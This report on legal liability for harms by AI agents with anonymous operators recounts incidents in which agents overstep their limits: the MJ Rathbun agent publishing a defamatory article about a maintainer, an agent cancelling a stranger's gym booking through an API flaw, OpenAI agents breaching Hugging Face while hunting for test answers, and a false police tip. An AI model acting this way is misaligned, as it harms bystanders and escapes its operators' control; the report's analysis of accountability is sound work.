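# Enforcing liability for harms caused by AI agents with anonymous operators

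## How an agent's operator can stay unknown

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a language model, to plan a task and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents as systems that "plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments". OpenAI released its first agent on 23 January 2025 (Kolt, 2026). It typed, clicked and scrolled through web pages to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. OpenAI named it Operator, but in this report an agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can direct or stop it.

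The same abilities let an agent publish a libel, run a fraud or break into a network. A court can't summon a program or collect money from it, so a victim who wants compensation needs a person or company to sue. Some laws now bar defendants from blaming the AI, but they help only once there is a defendant. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a ruling on the federal hacking law by the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states. The court ruled that a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing" that the law punishes. Techdirt added that figuring out which person is the challenging part.

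### The parties and what each can see

Agent software is often a small program running on an ordinary computer. It sends the model a description of the task and of what has happened so far, receives the next action as text, performs it, and sends back the result. This loop can repeat thousands of times without anyone watching.

A model vendor runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The operator's software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and each request includes a secret key that belongs to a customer account. The agent software runs either on a machine rented from a host or on the operator's home computer. Platforms such as GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, supply the accounts through which the agent acts on other people, including the victim.

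| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions, the agent's files, all of its accounts | Whatever the operator never bothered to read |
| Model vendor | The customer account, the payments, the requests and the model's replies | What the software did with the replies, and any work that went to another vendor |
| Host | The customer who rents the machine, its running times, its network connections | The content of encrypted traffic |
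| Platform | The account's posts and their times, the sign-up details, the network addresses of log-ins | Which model produced the posts, and who is behind a throwaway email address |
| Victim | The harmful act and an account name | Nearly everything else |

Only the operator can see all of an agent's activity, and the other records are not automatically linked. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains that an API key identifies a user or device to one service but does not identify the same customer to the next. A request can include the name of the AI system that sent it, but any attacker could copy the name. At a workshop on agents held by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), summarised in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, participants observed that current log-in and record-keeping practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online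 action. A log that is complete by those standards can still fail to show whether a person, an agent or both acted.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes the same difficulty from a legal perspective. In its hypothetical case, an agent commits network crimes for a user who is at best vaguely aware of them, and the question is whether the user or one of several AI developers should be held liable. In either case, somebody must first establish which AI system did what.

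### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented example so far began with a routine code review. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes proposed by outsiders go into the software. Matplotlib had received so many poor machine-written proposals that the project required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the change. Shambaugh described what happened in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on 12 February 2026.

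A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as "MJ Rathbun", proposed a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to an issue labeled "Good first issue", and its profile was full of crustacean emoji. The emoji pointed to OpenClaw, a free agent program. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that the program's creator embraced a lobster theme while renaming it twice. Shambaugh closed the request. He says he had written up the issue himself and had spent longer on the write-up and benchmarks than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it.

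The agent replied in the discussion thread with a link to an article on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", whose web address carries the date 11 February. The article, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". It drew on his record of code contributions and on personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and by his account it presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed up.

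From the outside, Shambaugh could see an account name, a blog and a set of timestamps. GitHub hosted both the code and, through its free web hosting, the blog that carried the article. Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, but for days nobody did. His third post on The Shamblog asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He proposed that anyone who claimed the agent send him a unique key in a message, then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts, which would prove they controlled the account without revealing their name.

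Shambaugh also asked for forensic help. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet that showed how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh used it to build a fuller data set. The account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. No person could have typed for 59 hours, but someone could still have given the agent a single instruction. Shambaugh also plotted activity by time of day, which can hint at a suspect's time zone. Much of the account's activity was in reply to other people's comments, so the plot mostly reflected when American GitHub users were active.

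Six days after the article, the operator came forward without giving a name. Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog reports the message. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator said OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files) with its own accounts, and described switching among models from several vendors so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published, and recalled telling the agent afterwards only that "you should act more professional".

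The operator's account of the virtual machine, the rotation of vendors and the light supervision has no outside confirmation, because the only activity logs anyone else has are GitHub's. The "soul" document, a plain-text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality, is slightly better supported. The operator and the agent each published a copy, and the two match except for some lines missing from the end of the agent's. The file told the agent to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and it contained nothing resembling an attempt to defeat a model's safeguards. But one person controlled both places where it was published, and Shambaugh acknowledges that it may have been made up.

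He gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human did the work and posed as an AI. Part of his case for the first is that the operator's message has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and the usual marks of machine prose. But the operator could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours and had every reason to play down their own part. Willison noted at the time that it is trivial to prompt a bot into such behaviour and stay in full control of it. The percentages are a careful guess by the article's target, but the person to find as a defendant is the same in all three cases.

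The agent kept running through those six days, submitting code to other projects and blogging about the experience. The operator never explained why it was still running. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The agent became inactive the day before his fourth post.

No lawsuit appears to have followed. The fourth post mentions none, and in it Shambaugh wrote that he had found clues to the operator's location and demographic but would not share them because he did not want a witch hunt. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes the operator only as an anonymous person. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI-related harms, still had an entry for the "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun". No court has considered whether the agent's article was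 defamatory, which in the United States would depend on whether it stated falsehoods as fact or only offered harsh opinions.

The news site Ars Technica covered the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had fabricated. Within days it withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks the usual reputational pressures worked in this case because more than 1,300 commenters knew exactly whom to be unhappy with.

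### Three situations

Shambaugh could not have told which of three situations he was in until the operator wrote. Each situation leaves different records, and a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

In situation (a), a hidden operator uses a vendor's model. The MJ Rathbun case belongs here if the operator told the truth. The vendor has good records, including a customer account, a means of payment, and perhaps the requests that produced the harmful text. But the victim has to find out which vendor to ask, and a blog post does not show whose model wrote it. This is harder when the operator rotates vendors, because each vendor then holds only part of the record. Attribution, which means linking an observed act to an account and then to the person behind it, therefore requires someone to match what the victim saw with what a vendor holds.

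In situation (b), a hidden operator runs a self-hosted agent, meaning one whose model runs on machines the operator controls. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) gives instructions for one such setup, in which three agents, one of them OpenClaw, use three different models on the user's own hardware and communicate through a chat server that the user also runs. No vendor is involved, so none has a log. The remaining traces are the platform's record of the account, the network address from which the agent connected, and the files on the operator's disk, which the operator can wipe.

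Operators who self-hosted used to have to settle for a much weaker model, which was a reason to ignore them when considering enforcement. That reason has largely gone. In July 2026, Willison described Kimi K3, an open-weight model, as able to stand "toe-to-toe" with proprietary frontier models. The largest open-weight models need more memory than a household computer has, so an operator who wants to run one will often rent machines. The host then has a customer record, even though no model vendor does.

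Situation (c) is an agent that still runs after its operator has abandoned it, or whose operator nobody can identify any longer. The MJ Rathbun set-up came close to this. The operator had told the agent to create its own cron jobs (scheduled reminders) to look for mentions, find projects and answer comments. An agent with a schedule like that can run without further instructions until the machine stops, a platform closes the account or the credit with a vendor runs out. A self-hosted agent doesn't depend on vendor credit. Shambaugh writes of people who start such agents and come back a week later to check on them, though some people may never come back.

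The old records in situation (c) may show who opened an account months ago, but not whether that person can still direct or stop the agent. The agent's own statements don't help. In one comment, the Rathbun agent said it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself.

Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), sorts deployments into three categories by how much outsiders know. One firm may build and deploy the agent, the developer and deployer may be separate but known, or neither may be identifiable. She tests each category against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. In the third category, all five doctrines fail, though at different points, because there is no one to bear the responsibility. Situation (c) belongs in that category. Situations (a) and (b) also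 appear to belong there when a victim first encounters them, but in (a), at least, the right record can move the case out of that category.

### Unknown and unreachable

Identifying an agent's operator does not guarantee that a victim can collect damages. The operator may be in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign ruling, or may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards. In either case, better tracing does not help the victim, who needs property within a court's reach or another party able to pay.

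Neither obstacle arose after agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California state court over its failure to control the agents. The nonprofit may lose, but it was suing a known company with a presence in California and a great deal of money, so the argument could start with what OpenAI knew and did.

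### From harm to payment

A claim for compensation has to pass through five links, and it fails if any one of them breaks.

1. **Harm.** The victim shows a wrongful act and a loss. Shambaugh had the article itself, but damage to a reputation is hard to price, and he thought his quick public reply had contained most of it.
2. **Account.** Evidence connects the act with a particular account, machine or network address. This was easy with MJ Rathbun, who published under an account name. An agent that breaks into a network through other people's computers leaves much less.
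3. **Person.** Somebody with records connects the account with a human being or a company. The MJ Rathbun case stopped here. Even the operator's message proved only control of the account.
4. **Judgment.** A court with power over that person finds them liable. If they never answer the claim, the court can give a default judgment, which is a ruling without a contest and often without a payment.
5. **Payment.** The victim collects, from the operator's assets, from an insurer, or from some other party that the law makes responsible.

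In situation (a), identifying the operator usually depends on whether a vendor's records can supply the third link. In situation (b), that link depends on the platform, the network provider and the operator's own mistakes. In situation (c), it may lead to a person who forgot the agent existed.

Stopping an agent requires less tracing than making someone pay for the harm it caused. GitHub could have suspended crabby-rathbun without knowing who ran it, though an operator with a virtual machine and a new email address can open another account the same day.

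## Laws that bar the "AI did it" defence, and their limits

A victim who identifies the operator still has to win the case, and the operator's most obvious defence is that nobody told the agent to do what it did. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. No defendant is known to have won with it before then, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The law also has no effect on an operator who can't be identified.

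### AB 316, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) adds one section, 1714.46, to the state's Civil Code. Section 1714 is California's general negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. This definition easily covers language-model agents, customer-service chatbots and driverless cars. It includes systems of varying autonomy, so showing that an agent was unusually independent does not help a defendant.

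The rule in subdivision (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. An operator has used the agent even if they never ordered the harmful act. A company that trained the underlying model has developed it, and someone who retrains a downloaded open-weight model has modified it. The rule treats hobbyists and corporations alike, but it doesn't obviously cover a company that only rents out the server. For the defendants it covers, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This bars a judge or jury from accepting the argument and the defendant from making it.

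Under subdivision (c), a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The defendant may also present evidence of the comparative fault of any other "person or entity", meaning their share of the blame. The law recognises an AI system as neither, so the natural reading is that a defendant can shift part of the blame to another company or a careless victim, but not to the agent.

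The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the original bill, which had no subdivision (c). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis for a June 2025 hearing, quotes their objection that a court might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence of causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The staff disagreed, saying that claimants would still have to establish every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it.

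Legislators wrote that answer into the bill anyway, in nearly the same words as the objection. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a 70–1 Assembly vote in May, a Senate amendment on 2 September, and final votes of 38–0 and 78–0 within a week of the amendment. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a co-sponsor's letter to the governor, credits the Senate amendments with removing the opposition.

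The compromise does not clearly separate the barred defence from permitted arguments about foreseeability. Suppose an operator tells an agent to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent breaks into a debtor's email account. The operator cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but can argue that no reasonable person would expect an invoicing agent to break into an email account, and that the usual limits were in place. Both arguments rest on the same logs and witnesses, so courts will have to decide case by case when a claim that the agent acted independently is really an argument about what the operator could have expected.

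Supporters presented the law mainly as a preventive measure. The committee's staff knew of "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses", and said existing law already held people responsible for carelessness with new technology. The Children's Advocacy Institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog, and pointed out that an AI has no insurance or bank account. It also predicted fewer motions, fewer appeals and earlier settlements, because a rich defendant could no longer spend years litigating whether a machine can take the blame. The savings in time and legal fees are probably the most tangible benefit to claimants. Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

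Utah adopted a narrower rule earlier, in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection statutes can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The committee gave only one example of a defendant trying the argument, a Canadian dispute over a few hundred dollars. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

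Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to a page with the correct policy. According to the committee's analysis, the airline also argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position implied, so Air Canada may never have said this explicitly. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

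Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, in which someone reasonably relies on a careless false statement and is harmed as a result. This is an old kind of claim, and the tribunal did not need a theory of machine autonomy to decide it. The decision does not bind any court in Canada or California, but it was useful to AB 316's backers because it showed that the argument could come up in a real case.

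Moffatt v. Air Canada was also an easy case because the operator was known. Moffatt had bought a ticket from the airline, and the chatbot answered questions about the airline's fares on its own website, so he knew whom to sue.

### What a claimant still has to prove

AB 316 removes the "AI did it" defence, but the claimant must still prove the claim, which is usually for negligence. Herbosch lists the elements: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the victim suffered harm, and the breach caused the harm.

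A negligence claim can fail because the defendant owed the victim no duty of care, whatever the agent did. Doctors owe a duty to their patients and drivers to other road users, whether or not they rely on AI, and people in general must take reasonable care not to create risks of physical harm. But agents that work through browsers and email accounts mostly cause lost money, lost data and damaged reputations. Herbosch warns that people who deploy agents don't always owe their victims a duty, and that victims sometimes can't recover purely economic loss in negligence, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or property. These victims may have to sue for fraud or bring another claim that depends on what the defendant intended.

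A court decides whether an operator breached a duty by asking whether a reasonable person would have relied on this agent in this way. Herbosch splits this into whether the operator chose an agent suited to the job and whether they supervised it properly. How much supervision is enough depends on a comparison that American courts take from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 shipping case. Skipping a precaution is negligent when its cost, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. For example, an approval step might cost an operator $500 a year in lost time and remove a 1% yearly risk of a $200,000 loss. P × L is $2,000, so leaving the step out is negligent. Where nobody can realistically check each action, as with an agent left alone for days, Herbosch instead asks whether it was reasonable to start the agent and keep using it.

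Operators have the most room to argue about foreseeability, because AB 316 expressly allows them to present evidence on it. Herbosch argues that the foreseeability test requires only that the defendant could foresee the category of harm, not the exact error, and so rejects many legal scholars' view that AI's unpredictability is fatal to negligence claims. But this argument assumes "weak" AI confined to specific tasks, whose failures fall into obvious groups, and Herbosch conceded that the position might change as agents gained autonomy. A 2026 agent can write code, publish articles and spend money in a single task, so it can cause many more kinds of harm.

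On the other hand, operators now have far more warning. In 2024, an operator could have been honestly surprised that a coding agent would attack a stranger's reputation. After a year of widely reported incidents, a court has good reason to expect operators to know that agents take shortcuts their users didn't ask for.

Claimants don't need to explain what went on inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. A court might similarly infer fault when an agent cancels a stranger's booking. It would find it harder to infer what the operator told the agent and how closely they watched it. That evidence is usually on the operator's machine, and a court has to know who the operator is before it can order them to hand it over.

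### Is the operator a principal?

A different theory starts from agency law, where an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the "principal", as an employee does for an employer. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. If the same rule covered software, a victim would have to prove much less about the operator.

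Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, come close to that position. They describe three routes to liability:

- **Acting through the agent.** A person answers for what the program does on their behalf. Contract law already works this way: a Connecticut statute says that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it.
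- **Poor training or supervision.** A person who uses a badly trained or badly controlled program is liable for their own carelessness, as an employer would be for putting an untrained worker on a dangerous job.
- **Hosting.** A person who offers a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

Intention is a harder problem. Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer meant or knew, and a program has no intentions in the human sense, so a defendant who acts through one might escape those rules. Ayres and Balkin would close this gap with objective standards. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It would also hold the people behind the program to reasonable care or a stricter standard, so that nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

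A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts set this high bar because people who fear lawsuits censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. For human users, they would keep the ordinary rules but count prompting a model for damaging material about a public figure, true or not, as actual malice. They would also require users to take reasonable steps to check output before spreading it.

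The second adjustment assumes that a person reads the text and decides whether to publish it. When an agent researches, writes and posts an article in one run, nobody does this, as the MJ Rathbun operator's account illustrates. A claimant would have to argue that letting the agent publish unread text was itself careless. That argument should succeed under Ayres and Balkin's general principle, but it extends their example, and a defendant would resist it.

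Herbosch rejects the analogy between AI agents and employees, and calls the discussion of vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, "misplaced". Current law treats agents as tools, so operators are liable only for their own carelessness. Herbosch also considers strict liability, which would apply however careful operators were, too rigid, and argues that an operator's responsibility should grow with how much they know about the agent's limits. For an operator who fully understands those limits, the result may come close to strict liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful.

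The disagreement matters to a victim who has identified an operator but can't get the operator's files. Under the agency theory, proving the agent's conduct and the operator's control of it might be enough. The tool theory also requires evidence of poor supervision, which the operator may have deleted.

There is hardly any disagreement about who pays. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the AI a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan makes a related point from two thousand years of history in an abstract published by Marginal Revolution. She argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but that it always worked through human officeholders who could be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced.

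### The gym booking

An Australian case from August 2026 shows how the rules might apply when the user is known. A man called Andrew in press reports used OpenClaw, the same free agent program as in the MJ Rathbun case, as a personal assistant. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives the fullest account. Andrew asked the agent to book his morning gym classes, and it found a way around the limit on how far ahead customers could reserve. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking system's API didn't check whether a user was allowed to cancel someone else's place. The agent tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list, and reported that this had worked and that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to put the other customer back, but it couldn't.

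Andrew told the story to ABC News and had his agent write to the software provider about the flaw. Some readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. No account mentions a lawsuit, and losing a place in a fitness class would hardly justify one.

If the displaced customer had sued Andrew in California, AB 316 would have stopped him from arguing that OpenClaw did it autonomously. He could still have raised nearly any other defence, such as that he had no reason to expect that asking for a better place on a list would make a stranger lose theirs. The exact wording of his request would matter, because an instruction would hurt his case more than a question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while Information Age reports that he asked whether it could.

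Andrew could also have argued that others shared the blame. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor, told Information Age that the gym's system reportedly didn't check whether users were authorised to cancel other people's bookings, which is evidence of the software provider's fault. Andrew was reportedly running the agent on Anthropic's Claude, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the latest models from the top labs usually refuse to do such things. A defendant could cite that remark against the model's vendor, or a claimant could cite it against a defendant who had chosen an older model.

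The next user will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the claimant can show the judge a government warning. A day after the story broke, the Australian government's cyber agency, ASD (2026), published a notice that used the incident to warn about agents that exploit loopholes. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

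Even if Andrew had kept quiet, the gym could probably have found him, because the agent booked classes for him and the records of the attack included his name. An agent that runs errands for its user tends to leave such records, but one that publishes insults or wrecks a server doesn't, because nobody has to show up in person to benefit.

### When the operator is missing

AB 316 limits what "the defendant" may assert in "an action against a defendant", so it has no effect on an operator who never appears in court. It also does not give the victim a right to see a platform's records, require anyone to keep logs, or create a presumption about who ran an agent.

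The wording does help if the victim can identify someone other than the operator who was involved. Model developers can usually be identified, and so can many of the people who write agent software. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, the Australian system that manages health data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). Public debate quickly turned to OpenAI's responsibility, as in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). In a California civil suit on similar facts, the company could not argue in its defence that its agent had acted alone.

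A developer sued over a stranger's agent has much stronger defences. It can argue that it owed the victim no duty, that it couldn't foresee this misuse, or that the missing operator was mostly at fault. Subdivision (c) preserves the last argument, and an absent operator is easy to blame because they aren't there to respond. Under California's Proposition 51 (1986), each defendant pays damages for non-economic harm, such as distress and injury to reputation, only in proportion to its fault, although any one of them may have to pay the whole economic loss. If a jury put 80% of the fault for a defamatory article on an unknown operator, the victim might collect only a fifth of the reputational damages from the developer.

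The victim must also work out which developer to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to defective software from December 2026, is a separate issue, as is when vendors and platforms should pay in the operator's place.

### What an anonymous operator expects to pay

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Herbosch states the standard economic result: a potential injurer takes a precaution when it costs less than the liability they would otherwise expect. For an operator who might never be found, that expectation is a product of four terms:

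**Expected payment = P(identified) × P(claimant wins) × P(collected) × damages**

P(claimant wins) is the chance of winning against an identified operator. P(collected) is the chance of getting the money after a win. The formula leaves out conscience, reputation and criminal penalties, which also restrain people.

In a hypothetical case, an agent will cause $200,000 of harm unless its operator spends $30,000 on a precaution, such as paying someone to approve its riskier actions. The precaution is worthwhile for society. There is a 20% chance that the operator is identified, then a 60% chance that it loses the case, and then a 50% chance that the victim collects.

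| Change to the starting figures | Identified | Claimant wins | Collected | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $12,000 |
| Liability rule favours claimants more | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $18,000 |
| Claimant always wins | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | $20,000 |
| Claimant always collects after a win | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | $24,000 |
| Better identification | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $36,000 |

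An operator who cares only about money will initially skip the precaution, because it costs $30,000 and the expected payment is only $12,000. If AB 316 raised the claimant's chance of winning to 90%, the expected payment would still be only $18,000. That is a very generous estimate of the law's effect, since the defence it bars had no known successes. Even if the claimant were certain to win, the expected payment would be $20,000. Tripling the chance of identification instead would raise it from $12,000 to $36,000, making the precaution cheaper.

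The result depends on the starting figures. If victims could identify 60% of operators but won only 20% of the cases against them, the liability rule would be the main obstacle, and a reform like AB 316 might help a great deal. This is roughly the situation when known companies face novel legal claims, which is what California's legislators had in mind. When operators are anonymous, the low figure is the share that victims can identify.

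The real figure may be worse than the one the formula gives, which is based on victims always pursuing a claim. The same multiplication gives the claim's value to the victim, which is $12,000 at the start. A victim who must commit more than that to tracing and legal fees, before knowing whether they will succeed, has no financial reason to begin. If operators know this, their expected payment is close to zero.

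### Multiplying the damages

A long-standing proposal is to charge wrongdoers who are caught more, to make up for those who escape. Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* showed that a state can catch fewer offenders and keep the same deterrence if it raises the penalty in proportion. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied the idea to civil cases in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Their rule sets damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay for it.

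In the example, that probability is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.06. The multiplier is 1/0.06, about 16.7, so the award is about $3.3 million. A 6% chance of paying $3.3 million has an expected cost of $200,000, which equals the harm, so the operator would spend $30,000 to avoid the harm.

American courts would struggle to award that much. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and an operator who was merely inattentive may have shown none of them. The punitive part here would also be nearly 16 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

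A bigger award also adds no deterrence when the operator can't pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause behave as if the harm were only as large as their assets. Suppose the operator has $250,000 that a court could reach. They can lose no more than that, however large the judgment, and a 6% chance of losing it costs them $15,000 in expectation, which is less than the $30,000 precaution. With these probabilities, the precaution is worth its cost only to operators with at least $500,000 at risk, since 6% of $500,000 is $30,000. Many people who run agents at home have far less than that, so the multiplier doesn't change their behaviour.

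The multiplier is calculated as if the chance of identification were fixed, but operators with more money can also lower that chance by hiding better. If an operator can cut it from 20% to 2%, the expected payment with ordinary damages of $200,000 falls from $12,000 to $1,200, so hiding is worth up to $10,800. With the multiplied award, the expected payment falls from $200,000 to $20,000, so hiding is worth up to $180,000. If hiding costs $5,000, the operator's total expected cost under the multiplied award is $25,000. This is less than the price of the precaution, so the operator hides instead and the harm still happens. A set-up like the one MJ Rathbun's operator described can cost much less than $5,000.

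## Tracing harmful behaviour to a model account

When an anonymous operator uses a vendor's model, a record that could identify them usually exists. But the victim has no access to the vendor's logs, and the vendor doesn't know what to look for in them.

### Two halves of the evidence

The victim often knows exactly what the agent did and when. The model vendor has the requests and replies that produced those actions, grouped into sessions (continuous runs of work), but nothing marks which of the millions of sessions caused the harm.

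In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) treat linking harmful behaviour to a model account as a security problem in its own right. They concede that human attackers leave the same gap between behaviour and account, and that investigators can close it for a single incident by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and legal process. But each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and they worry that agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

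### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of their hacking ability, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face didn't know that the agents were OpenAI's or what they were looking for.

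Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without learning who was behind it. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and its AI tools reconstructed the sequence of events in hours. It determined that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. But it described the model as "still not known" and could not say whether it was a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without naming a suspect.

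The traces visible to Hugging Face often led to bystanders. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents logged in with Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed online. They relayed some of their traffic through an application belonging to another company's customer, and passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but didn't at first connect them with news of the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third-party account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of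 those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible.

The two companies made the connection because both had the same credentials, server name and account name on file. They had no standard procedure for comparing these records. They found the match a week after the intrusion ended, and only because OpenAI was investigating what looked like a separate problem. OpenAI was also both the vendor and the operator, and the alert concerned its own internal systems. An ordinary customer's agent attacking Hugging Face would probably not have triggered it.

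### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through their website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. The model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

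The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. They had had the evidence all along, but no reason to think that it came from an AI agent or had anything to do with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among the four kinds of behaviour found, and says the company notified each government agency involved. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have told the police, and the tip would probably still be marked as spam.

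A vendor that wants to find such cases by itself has to search an enormous number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, filtered them to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

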